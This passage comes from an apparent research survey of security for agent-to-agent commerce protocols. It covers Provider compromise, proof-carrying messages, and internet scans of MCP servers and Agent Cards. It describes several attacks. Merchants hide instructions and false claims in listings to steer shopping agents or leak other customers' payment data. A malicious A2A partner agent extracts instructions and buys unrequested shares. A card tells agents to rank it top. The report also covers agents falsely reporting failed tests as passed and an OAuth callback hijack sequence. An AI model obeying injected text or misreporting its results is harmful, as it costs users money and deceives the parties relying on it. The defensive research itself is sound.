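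According to the slides, a Provider divided into seven groups of servers could support about 270 million agents. This figure probably assumes that tokens last a day, since the highest reported throughput, 200,000 requests a minute, comes to 288 million requests a day. Shorter-lived tokens would be safer, but the same servers could support fewer agents.

### If the Provider is compromised

SAGA relies on the Provider to follow the rules. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examined what happens when it doesn't. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru had also worked on SAGA. They and Laws found that an attacker who controls parts of the Provider could

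- keep users or agents out of the system,
- register users without checking that they are real people,
- steal personal data,
- ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent,
- let agents contact each other against the owner's policy, or
- block contact that the policy allows.

In the SAGA prototype, the certificate authority is part of the Provider, so an attacker who took over both could also issue certificates to impostors.

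SAGA can run the Provider on several servers, which protects it against crashes but not against malicious servers. Laws and colleagues built a version that tolerates some malicious servers by requiring the servers to agree on every operation. It needs 3f + 1 servers to withstand f malicious ones and reaches only about 1% of SAGA's throughput. It also doesn't stop a malicious server from leaking data.

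Two versions with less overhead detect misbehaviour after it happens. In one, the cloud operator compares the Provider's traffic with the changes in its database, which keeps about 95% of SAGA's throughput. In the other, users send test requests with known correct answers, such as a request to contact an agent whose policy forbids it, which keeps about 85%.

Suppose an auditor makes m tests every δ seconds, the Provider cheats with probability α on each, and a test detects cheating with probability q. The expected time until detection is

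δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

If auditors run four tests every 15 seconds, the Provider cheats one time in ten, and the tests detect any cheating that occurs during them, the expected time to detection is about 44 seconds. The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. A Provider that cheated only the merchant's agent could pass every test for months. The cloud operator should be able to catch this through monitoring, but the merchant then has to trust the operator.

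### What each prototype leaves unprotected

| Event in Ana's purchase | Reimbursement prototype | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown agent contacts the merchant | Rejected, because the merchant has no key for it | Rejected, unless the contact policy allows it |
| A gateway that decrypts traffic changes the price | Rejected, because the signature covers the order | Accepted, because the token doesn't cover the order |
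| The broker uses Ana's approval for a second order | Rejected, if the merchant still has its replay record | Accepted within the token's limits, because SAGA doesn't record her approval |
| The broker raises Ana's spending limit | Accepted, if the broker has the shared key | Accepted, because SAGA has no spending limit to check |
| The merchant wants to stop dealing with the broker | No method provided | The owner can block the broker from getting new one-time keys |
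| A prompt injection makes the shopping agent order the watch | Accepted | Accepted |

SAGA controls contact between pairs of agents, so the merchant can decide whether to deal with the broker but can't learn from SAGA what Ana authorized. The reimbursement prototype carries that information across two hops but relies on keys distributed beforehand. The two could work together, because SAGA's secure connection can carry A2A messages and its register could supply the keys. The combination would still need an origin signature and a check that scopes never widen.

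It would still accept the watch order. The attackers in these experiments forged, altered or reused messages and credentials, or had valid ones of their own, but none tried to mislead an honest agent into signing a bad order.

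## Experiments with senders that lie or have been manipulated

Suppose the broker's agent tells the merchant that Ana approved the order when she didn't. The message arrives unaltered over a genuine TLS connection, signed with the broker's own key. The checks in the earlier experiments compare a message with what its sender wrote, so they can't detect that the sender lied.

The broker's owner may be dishonest, but an honest company's agent can send the same message after a prompt injection, or because its language model wrongly marks a failed step as successful.

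### Claims with evidence attached

In October 2026 Bravish Ghosh published *PCM*, a protocol for "proof-carrying messages". In its main example, one agent asks another to refund 120 dollars on order 81. The first agent claims that it fetched the order from a particular server, that Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars for this order, and that the refund software passed its tests. Normally the second agent would have to accept these claims without proof.

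PCM takes the keys away from the agent and gives them to a separate service, the *attesting signer*, which also keeps a log that the agent can't write to. The refund would work like this:

1. Before each tool call, the agent goes to the signer. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and logs the decision.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs a tool itself, the log marks the result as the agent's own report.
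3. The agent writes its message and attaches the log records that support each claim.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce, then signs the message. It signs only in the name of the agent that asked.
5. The receiver checks everything offline, using public keys that it stored in advance.

The receiver doesn't need the whole log to check a record. The signer hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains:

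parent = SHA-256(1, left hash, right hash)

(The 1 distinguishes these hashes from those of the records, which use a 0.) The signer then signs the root together with n, the number of records. To show that a record is in the log, the agent sends the record and about log₂ n other hashes (20 for a million records), from which the receiver recomputes the root. If the agent has changed the record, the result won't match the signed root.

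The receiver gives each claim one of three results:

| Result | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | A record that someone other than the agent wrote shows what the agent claims | The executor ran the tests and they passed |
| Unproven | There is no evidence, or only the agent's own report, or the receiver can't be certain that a record matches | The agent reports that it ran the tests itself |
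| Failed | The claim is malformed, the evidence doesn't verify, or the records don't support the claim | The executor's record shows that the tests failed |

The receiver rejects the message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven claims as resting only on the sender's word.

Version 0.1 handles only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. Even these need strict rules. An agent chooses the names of its own calls, so it could get Alice to approve reading a file, label that call "refund-81-approved" and then truthfully claim that she approved it. The receiver therefore requires three linked records, containing Alice's answer, the question she was asked and the tool call behind the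 question. The agent can also ask the receiver to check that the approval covers the current request.

PCM passes on authority through grants, which start with a person's approval and can only narrow as they are passed on. A first grant lasts at most 24 hours, and nobody can revoke it before it expires. The signer that signs a message must also have signed every grant in it. Ana's shopping agent and the broker belong to different companies, which would probably use different signers, so the broker couldn't present a grant that came from Ana. PCM currently suits teams of agents within one company better than Ana's purchase.

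### What the proofs assume

Ghosh proves several theorems about the protocol. The main ones are:

- If a message verifies, the signer signed exactly this text for the agent named as its sender.
- If the evidence verifies, the signer really wrote those records during the sender's session.
- A claim that rests only on the agent's own reports is never proven.
- Authority never grows along a chain of grants.
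- A receiver accepts each message at most once, even if it restarts in between.

For the theorem on authority, let C₀ be the conditions that a person approved, Cₙ the conditions in the last grant, and Sat(C) the set of requests that meet the conditions C. If the receiver accepts the grants, then

request ∈ Sat(Cₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(C₀)

The replay theorem depends on the rule that a receiver restarting with an empty memory must refuse every message signed before the restart. The reimbursement prototype did not have this rule.

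The proofs show that an attacker who broke one of these properties could also forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash. But the proofs assume that the signer and the executors are honest. Someone who stole the signer's key could send messages as any agent, fake a person's approval and fabricate log records, because the same key signs all three. Outside witnesses can countersign the log, which would expose changes to past records, but they don't countersign messages or grants.

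With PCM, the merchant must therefore trust whoever runs the signer instead of the agent. If the broker's own company runs it, the merchant is protected against a manipulated broker agent but not against a dishonest broker. An independent signer would protect against both, but the broker would have to send every tool call through an outside firm.

Even with an honest signer, a manipulated agent can request anything that its grants allow.

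### A test with 712 lies

To test the protocol, Ghosh generated 926 messages from real runs of the software. Programs ran test suites, fetched web pages from a local server and wrote files, while test identities approved or refused requests. The generator labelled each message from its own record of what happened, not from a verifier's answer. The label for a claim about tests, for example, depended on the latest run of the suite.

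Of these messages, 712 were lies of 16 kinds. Some were false statements, such as a claim that failed tests had passed. Others were altered log records, replays, widened grants, or web addresses spelled so that two programs would read them differently. The remaining 214 included honest messages, some of them stripped of their evidence.

Ghosh then compared PCM with plain A2A and with models of six other protocols:

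| Receiver | Lies accepted | Share | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 100% | Nothing |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 | 100% | Nothing, because the signature covers only the card |
| uAgents, Fetch.ai's agent framework | 702 | 98.6% | Replays meant for another receiver |
| HTTP Message Signatures with a replay check | 682 | 95.8% | 30 of the 50 replays |
| SCITT, a standard for logging signed supply-chain statements | 550 | 77.2% | Claims with forged or missing log evidence |
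| Verifiable Intent | 509 | 71.5% | Mostly false approvals and grants |
| AP2 | 504 | 70.8% | Mostly false approvals and grants |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP Message Signatures together | 365 | 51.3% | Anything that one of the three stops |
| PCM | 10 | 1.4% | Everything except stale evidence |

HTTP Message Signatures stopped none of the false statements, because the agent signed them with its own key. SCITT can confirm that a record is in a log but has no rule for checking whether the record supports the claim, so a liar can attach a genuine record of something else.

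All 10 lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence. For a later version of PCM, Ghosh proposes that the agent also send every record from its session since the event it cites, which would expose the failed run.

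The comparison reflects less badly on the other protocols than the table suggests. Ghosh designed both PCM and the test, and the percentages depend on the chosen mix of lies. Ghosh added the six rivals after seeing PCM's results and modelled them from their specifications instead of running their software. Most of them were not designed to judge whether a statement is true. AP2, for example, has no mandate for test results, servers or files, which 450 of the 712 lies concern. It accepted 54 of the other 262, about a fifth. That share may be too low, since AP2 rejected 63 approval lies only because the test data lacked values that Ghosh's model of AP2 needed. If it had accepted those too, the figure would be 45%.

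In its first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, or 3.3%. For example, receivers accepted Alice's approval of a 5-dollar refund as support for a 50-dollar one, so Ghosh added the check on what an approval covers. The final score of 1.4% therefore comes largely from messages that had already helped to improve the design. A new set of lies, written by someone else, would be a better test.

PCM rejected 626 lies outright and marked another 76 "accept-unproven". If a careless receiver acted on those as well, 86 lies would succeed, or 12%. Ghosh's plan was for PCM to accept no lies and prove at least 99% of well-supported honest claims, but it missed both targets. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. In the other two, the agent had reached the server but received a "not found" error, which the log recorded as a failed call.

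The overhead is small. A message with one claim takes up 4 to 6 kilobytes, and checking it takes about a millisecond. The sender may have to wait a second for the log to update.

The test shows convincingly that adding signatures from the sender doesn't make its statements any more reliable. The receiver needs a record from someone else and a rule that connects the record to the claim. For Ana, though, many important claims have no such record. For example, no tool call can prove that a jacket was the best choice.

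### Shopping agents that believe the merchant

Merchants have an obvious motive to influence that choice, and shopping agents have to read what merchants write.

For *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2, Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary listings, no irrelevant product came first in ten trials. After the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, that product came first in all ten. In ten further trials, a dishonest user tried to talk the agent into revealing another customer's data and succeeded twice. The mandates stayed valid throughout. The test was small, used a single shopping request, and measured rankings rather than purchases. The data leaks also point to a weak wallet service, which should have refused to release another customer's details whatever the agent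 asked.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study. These researchers had earlier proposed a consent state for A2A. They used AP2's own sample software, version 0.2, without changing it. The user was honest, and the attacker was a merchant who controlled only its own listings. They tried three attacks:

| Attack | What the merchant's text makes the agent do | Success rate | Trace it leaves |
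|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Ask the wallet for another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials | A request that names the wrong account |
| Branded Whisper | Put together a basket with an extra item, a changed price or a different payee | 56% of 50 trials | A basket that doesn't match the listing |
| Selection Whisper | Recommend the more expensive of two suitable products | 73% of 90 trials | None |

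No signature failed in any of these attacks. In Vault Whisper, the agent looks up the payment methods before any mandate exists, so there is no signature to check. Branded Whisper produces a valid signature on the wrong content. In Selection Whisper, even the content is accurate. The basket contains a real product at its advertised price, but the agent chose it for a bad reason.

The success rates are for attacks that the researchers had improved by trial and error. Rewording alone raised the success rate of Vault Whisper from 32% to 90% and that of Branded Whisper from 14% to 56%. A determined merchant could do the same, but the rates don't show how often an average malicious listing would work. The rows also don't all use the same model. The Selection Whisper result comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attack succeeded in only 23% of trials on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which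 is the sample software's default.

### Why a false fact works better than an order

Selection Whisper uses a false claim instead of an instruction. For example, a merchant might state that its 90-euro jacket has been discontinued and that the 118-euro one replaces it. AI companies train models to ignore orders that appear in web pages, but this claim only provides information, and the model draws its own conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an injected instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios differed.

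A shopping agent can't ignore all such statements, because shops do discontinue products. It has to judge which ones to believe, and models vary widely in how well they do this. Selection Whisper succeeded in 23% to 73% of trials on the 17 versions of Google's models that Louck and colleagues tested, in 41% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in about 1% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Size and price didn't predict the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, accepted the false claim in 67% of trials.

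Claude Opus 5 resisted by declining to recommend the unfamiliar brand, suggesting a third product, or checking the stock with the merchant. Checking makes sense if someone else tampered with the listing, but it doesn't help if the merchant is lying. The merchant can't choose which model Ana's agent uses, and Ana may not know which one it is, so neither can count on this resistance.

The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest version of the false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it fetched the same text from a web page. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. Shopping agents fetch most of their information, so protection that works only on pasted text is of little use to them. In a smaller test of the premium version, the assistant once identified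 the text as a probable attack, yet it followed the same page in 11 of 13 trials.

### What AP2's limits and a new defence can catch

The sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked left AP2's optional spending conditions empty. The researchers then applied two of AP2's checks to the results of further attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum equal to the advertised price stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither check stopped any of the 597 baskets with an extra item, because their totals hadn't changed. AP2's list of permitted items should catch these, since it rejects any basket with an extra item, but the researchers didn't apply it.

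Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP. Against Vault Whisper, it takes the customer's identity from the login session, so the agent can't name another account. Against Branded Whisper, it keeps a copy of the listing that the agent displayed and compares the signed basket with it. These comparisons are exact, so clever wording can't defeat them. In the tests, they blocked all seven kinds of altered basket and no legitimate ones.

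The same comparisons accepted all 68 baskets from successful Selection Whisper attacks, as they should, because the baskets matched the listings. For this attack, A-VIP asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 baskets, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product. The other eight stated a budget, which the rule treats as permission to spend up to that amount.

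The researchers say that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That doesn't seem true for Ana. Her limit is 120 euros, so the rule wouldn't make her agent check with her if a false claim led it to choose the 118-euro jacket over the 90-euro one. The budget usefully caps her loss at 30 euros, but she still buys the wrong jacket.

No real shoppers took part in these trials. When Ana approves a final basket, she might notice an item she didn't ask for, but she is less likely to notice that a cheaper jacket is missing, because the basket shows only what she is about to buy.

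Google accepted the credential leak as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the study appeared. It was still reviewing the findings about product choice.

### False terms that the user signs

A manipulated agent can also mislead the user about the limits themselves. *Beyond the Mandate* demonstrates this with a shopper who wants a camera for at most 50 dollars and plans to leave the purchase to an agent:

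1. The company behind the agent has updated the instructions for the part that checks limits. It now tolerates a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
2. The merchant's terms state that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorization for up to 80 dollars, and that the payee will be settled later.
3. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of 80 dollars and no restriction on the payee.
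4. The approval screen describes the extra 30 dollars as headroom. The shopper sees no warning and approves.
5. The merchant charges 80 dollars for the camera.

Every signature is valid, and the final price is within the limit the shopper signed. The screen hid nothing, but it presented the merchant's excuse as if it were a normal part of checkout. The researchers propose that ordinary code compare the draft with the shopper's stated limit and reject anything higher. This works for a number like 50 dollars, as long as the code gets it from the shopper and not the agent.

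In another of their demonstrations, a fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent. AP2's sample software lets the agent attach unsigned information about the risk of fraud. The fraudster's agent reports a low risk and claims that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so the payment companies skip that check. Requiring the agent to sign this information would not prevent the fraud, because the agent could sign false information. The researchers want the information to come from an authorized source, such as the trusted surface.

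The researchers ran these demonstrations on a system they built because no complete AP2 system was publicly available. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work under the stated conditions, such as the loosened instructions in the camera example, but not how many real systems meet those conditions.

### An A2A partner that manipulates its client

A dishonest agent can adapt its attack to the answers it gets, unlike a merchant's listing, which is fixed text. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with two agents connected over A2A. The user's financial assistant passed questions about market news to a research assistant that the attacker controlled.

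A2A lets an agent ask for more information before it finishes a task, and the research assistant exploited this in two demonstrations. In one, it asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its earlier conversation with the user, its instructions and a description of its tools. In the other, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had never asked for. It then delivered the requested news summary, which is all the user would have seen in an ordinary chat window.

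Mutual TLS would have confirmed that the text came from the research assistant, because the attack didn't break the connection or forge a message. Palo Alto Networks says that the attack exploits no flaw in A2A itself, and that signed Agent Cards prevent impersonation but don't stop a trusted agent from turning malicious. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that an Agent Card can itself carry a prompt injection.

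Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, gave no success rate and had not seen the technique in real use. The two demonstrations show only that the attack is possible. Still, they involve the kind of relationship A2A is meant for, in which one company's agent relies on another's for specialist work.

The company mainly recommends pausing before any sensitive action to ask the user through a channel that the language model can't influence, much as AP2 does with its trusted surface. It also suggests comparing each new request from the other agent with the original task. This would probably catch a share purchase in the middle of a request for news, but clarifying questions are harder to judge because an honest research assistant asks them too.

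User confirmation would have stopped the share purchase, because a purchase is a single action that software can recognise and hold back. It would have stopped the leak only if the user had to approve every answer, because the financial assistant gave the information away gradually during a normal conversation.

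## Scans and case reports of systems in use

Laboratory attacks show how someone could fool a shopping agent, but not how many real systems have basic protections such as a login. Researchers scan the internet to find that out, and engineers report what happened when they used a protocol in practice. Most scans so far cover MCP, which connects agents to tools, so they are only indirect evidence about traffic between agents. The scans are still relevant to Ana's purchase because her shopping agent may use MCP to search a product database or reach her account at a shop.

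### Counting MCP servers that need no login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, from May 2026, reports the most detailed scan. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for traces that MCP software leaves in its replies, such as a header called mcp-session-id. After removing duplicates, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and kept those that gave a proper MCP reply, which left 7,973 live servers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

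| How clients log in | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers can reasonably go without a login, such as one that lets agents browse a shop's public catalogue. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, let anyone who connected search a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal, with more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The share of servers that leak private data is therefore probably much smaller than the 40.55% that have no login.

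The totals also depend on the search method. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 MCP servers that needed no credentials, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). That is almost four times the 3,233 above, from the same month. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that its probe listed each server's tools but never ran them, so this count doesn't show how much harm an outsider could do either.

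### Every tested login had a flaw

The researchers then tested servers that use OAuth. Of the 2,428 such servers, they considered only the 1,118 that offer *dynamic client registration*, which lets a new client register itself, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly and 316 behind corporate access controls. This left 119 servers that they could test from start to finish, all of which had at least one flaw.

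The most common flaw concerns the callback address, which is where the server sends the one-time code after a user clicks "Allow". Suppose a shop where Ana has an account runs an MCP server with this flaw:

1. An attacker registers a new client with the shop and gives evil.example as its callback address. The shop accepts this and issues a client ID.
2. The attacker sends Ana a link to the shop's real login page, with that client ID in the link.
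3. Ana recognises the shop, signs in and clicks "Allow".
4. The shop sends the one-time code to evil.example.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use Ana's account as if it were her agent.

The researchers confirmed this flaw in a server that gives AI coding tools access to error reports, among others.

Another common flaw concerns a protection called PKCE, which MCP relies on because an agent running on a user's computer can't keep a long-term secret safe. For each login, the client invents a random value v and sends only its hash,

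c = SHA-256(v)

When the client later exchanges the code for a token, it has to reveal v, and the server checks that the hash matches. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it without v. But 81 of the 119 servers let a client leave out PKCE or use a weak version that sends v itself instead of the hash. PKCE also can't stop the attack on Ana above, because the attacker starts that login and chooses v.

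| Flaw | Servers affected | How the researchers tested for it |
|---|---|---|
| The server lets a new client register any callback address | 114 | Registered a client with a hostile address |
| The server accepts logins with weak PKCE or none | 81 | Read the traffic, then weakened or removed the PKCE values |
| The consent page doesn't show the callback address | 72 | Looked at the page in a browser |
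| The server accepts a different callback address from the registered one | 28 | Changed the address in a login request |
| The server accepts a client ID that it never issued | 12 | Sent an invented ID |
| The MCP server requires PKCE from clients but doesn't use it with the service behind it | 12 | Compared the two logins in recorded traffic |
| An attacker can change a forwarding address hidden inside the request | 7 | Decoded the address, changed it and sent it back |
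| The same one-time code works twice | 6 | Sent a used code again |
| The value that ties a reply to the user's session is missing or predictable | 3 | Read the traffic |

The researchers ran most of these tests with software that watched and altered the traffic of an ordinary MCP client. It raised 379 alerts. They checked each by hand, confirmed 325 and dismissed 54, mostly because the software had stopped following redirects before the server made its own check. The counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. The researchers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Nine of the flaws now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of those concern registration.

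The finding that every server had a flaw is less alarming than it sounds, partly because of how the servers were selected. All 119 offered dynamic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw, and the selection left out servers behind corporate controls, which may be better protected. It is also debatable whether accepting any callback address is a flaw, since a server designed to work with unfamiliar agents has to accept unfamiliar addresses. This becomes dangerous when the consent page doesn't tell the user where the authorization code will go, as was the case on 72 servers. Ordinary websites do badly on such tests too. An earlier study cited by the researchers found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat open. But in that study, weakening PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers here, so MCP does seem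 to be behind the rest of the web.

The researchers attribute this partly to how quickly MCP changed. It had no login requirements when it appeared in November 2024, adopted OAuth four months later and changed its preferred registration method in November 2025. Many developers appear to have built just enough for clients to connect.

Nobody seems to have run the same tests on A2A agents. A2A also uses OAuth for logins, so weak PKCE and careless handling of callback addresses could easily recur there. Open registration may be rarer, because companies that use A2A usually register with each other beforehand.

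### Logins that come with the hosting platform

Someone other than the developer may decide whether a server requires a login. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took 179 server addresses from two public directories. These were all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that also hosts servers. Only 76 of the 179 were reachable.

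| Where the server runs | Login required | Open | Connection failed during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery (56 servers) | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Elsewhere (20 servers) | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Smithery puts a gateway with an OAuth login in front of the servers it hosts, so they are protected even if their developers never think about security. This would explain why none of the Smithery servers was open. Sohail cautions that the figures can't prove cause, because developers who care about security might also be more likely to choose Smithery, but that alone would hardly explain why there were no open servers at all.

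Excluding failed connections, 7 of the 17 servers outside Smithery (41%) were open, almost the same share as in the larger study. The match may be chance, because with a sample of 17 the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The data are also old. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, although the paper appeared in 2026.

The two studies are still compatible. FOFA and Shodan tend to miss servers behind content delivery networks, which receive traffic on a website's behalf, and 65 of Sohail's 76 servers answered from one such network, Cloudflare's. The larger study therefore probably describes mainly servers that developers run on their own machines. If so, a platform that turns logins on by default may improve security more than another recommendation in the specification would.

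A fault at Cloudflare could cut agents off from most of these servers at once, and Cloudflare can probably read much of their traffic, since the encrypted connection is likely to end on its machines. Sohail could check tool descriptions for hidden instructions only on the seven open servers, where a scanner found nothing harmful, because the rest require a login. The company behind Ana's shopping agent would also need an account with each of those servers before it could inspect the tools.

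### Signatures and logins on public Agent Cards

Anyone can read A2A's public Agent Cards without logging in, which should make them easier to study. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This is probably an undercount, because they accepted only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which excludes many older cards. A search of registered domains can also miss cards on subdomains such as agent.merchant.example.

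A smaller search had more success because it looked in more likely places. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, tried 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces and found cards from 65 providers. Fifteen of these were at an address that A2A has since abandoned, where a current client wouldn't look. Lane's finding that only 10 of the 65 cards follow the specification is doubtful, because it counts the field supportedInterfaces as an error and version 1.0 requires that field. Lane also found that several well-formed cards lead to MCP servers. Their publishers apparently wanted a standard way to describe a service and had no plans to exchange tasks with other agents, so even a valid card is weak evidence that a company uses A2A.

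Neither search reports how many cards are signed. The only count is in *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, for which Pico collected cards from a public registry and the web in May 2026. None was signed except Pico's own, and six declared no login scheme.

| Search | Cards | Signed | No login scheme declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | 310 | Not reported | Not reported |
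| Lane | 65 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pico | 17 | 0 | 6 |

Pico's finding of no signatures on 17 cards is weak evidence about cards in general. Even a random sample with that result would be compatible with as many as 16% of all cards having signatures, and this sample wasn't random. Pico also left out some cards that crashed its auditing tool. It sells trust services for agents and advises publishers to put the signature in a field called card_signature, whereas A2A's own field is called signatures. If the tool looked only for card_signature, it would have missed a standard signature. Signed cards are still probably rare, because signing is optional and became part of a stable version only in March 2026. A broker that refused all unsigned cards today would probably find few merchants to deal with.

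No published scan seems to count how many cards list OAuth, an API key or mutual TLS as a login scheme, or to test whether agents enforce what their cards declare. A card could list OAuth while the agent behind it accepts requests from anyone. Researchers could test enforcement by sending each agent a harmless request without credentials and recording whether it refuses, much as the MCP researchers did.

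Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people read all 310 cards, and they judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, and its description told other agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". Finding only one malicious card is encouraging, although the readers judged only the text and didn't check whether the agents do what their cards advertise.

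Language models varied in how well they did the same job. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 doubtful cards and 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also almost half of the harmless ones, so a broker that relied on it would turn away many honest merchants.

### How widely companies use A2A

Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced the usual adoption figure for A2A, "more than 150 organizations", in April. It was up from more than 50 a year earlier, and the announcement also reported 22,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. These figures measure interest, since an organisation can support a standard without running any agents on it, and a GitHub star is little more than a bookmark. The 150 figure also comes from A2A's host, and the Agentic AI Foundation was still giving it in August.

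Named deployments are better evidence. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run A2A agents on their cloud platforms.

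Scans of public cards would miss most of this activity because it takes place on phones and inside company networks. The 310 public cards therefore understate the use of A2A, while the 150 supporters probably overstate it. A count of tasks passed between different companies' agents would be more useful than either, but nobody seems to have published one. Systems in use are also slow to adopt new versions. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 close to release, yet Eon was still running 0.3 in late August.

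Registrations can be even more misleading. ERC-8004, a rival approach to trust between agents, is a standard for listing agents on public blockchains, where other agents can look them up and rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one declared service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. Many of the rest were empty entries created in bulk.

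The researchers also found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 59% to 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Every review comes from an account with its own private key, so the signatures are genuine, but one person can create as many accounts as they like. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six US cents, so a merchant that checked the broker's rating there would learn very little from it.

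### How Eon passed on the user's identity

Eon, the cloud data company that found A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, had to solve this problem for its own assistant, Buzz. Buzz answers questions about a company's data and passes many of them to specialist agents. About twenty specialists run inside the same program. Eon's engineers used A2A for agents that had to run elsewhere, including any that a customer's own team might build and connect.

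The specialist agent that answers questions about business data needs the identity of the employee asking, because teams and regions can define "active customer" differently and employees have different access rights. Without that identity, the agent would answer every question as the same general service account.

Eon's engineers put the user's identity into A2A's context ID, the label for a conversation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it has the form

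ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}

For a question from an employee called Maria, it might be ADK/buzz/maria/42. The specialist splits the text at the slashes to find Maria's name, then reads the data catalogue with her own access token, so she gets only what her role allows.

The engineers say this works because they own both ends of the connection. Another company's agent would have no reason to look for a name in a context ID and would treat the whole text as a meaningless label. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients against supplying their own context ID unless they understand how the server will process it, which Eon's engineers do because they wrote the server.

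Owning both ends also matters for security, because it lets Eon control which programs call its specialist. A context ID isn't signed, so any program that can call the specialist could write ADK/buzz/finance-director/42 instead. If Maria's token arrives with the request, the specialist can check that it matches the name in the ID. But if the specialist uses that name to look up a stored token, a caller can open another user's data by writing that user's name. A merchant that accepts orders from unfamiliar brokers can't limit its callers the way Eon can.

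The workaround is therefore least useful for agents that customers build themselves, which were Eon's main reason for choosing A2A. For these agents, an OAuth token that names both Maria and Buzz would be safer, if the customer's agent trusts the server that issued it. Eon's engineers would like A2A to have a standard place for the identity of the person asking.

Eon's experience confirms that the gap Lotfi and colleagues found by studying the specification also causes trouble in practice, even for a team that is happy with A2A. The criticism is somewhat more credible because the foundation in charge of A2A published it. But one company's experience can't show how often others run into this problem.

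### Exposed keys and misused authority

The MCP researchers confirmed flaws that would let outsiders act as a user's agent, but they didn't check whether criminals had done so. One incident in early 2026 exposed the credentials of a very large number of agents.

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents write the posts. Each agent identifies itself with an API key, which works like a bearer token. Shortly after the site opened in January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The database didn't limit what a visitor could do with that key, so Wiz could read about 1.5 million agents' API keys, along with email addresses and private messages, and could change posts. Anyone else who found the database key could have posted as any agent on the site. Wiz did not show that anyone had done so. Moltbook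 fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

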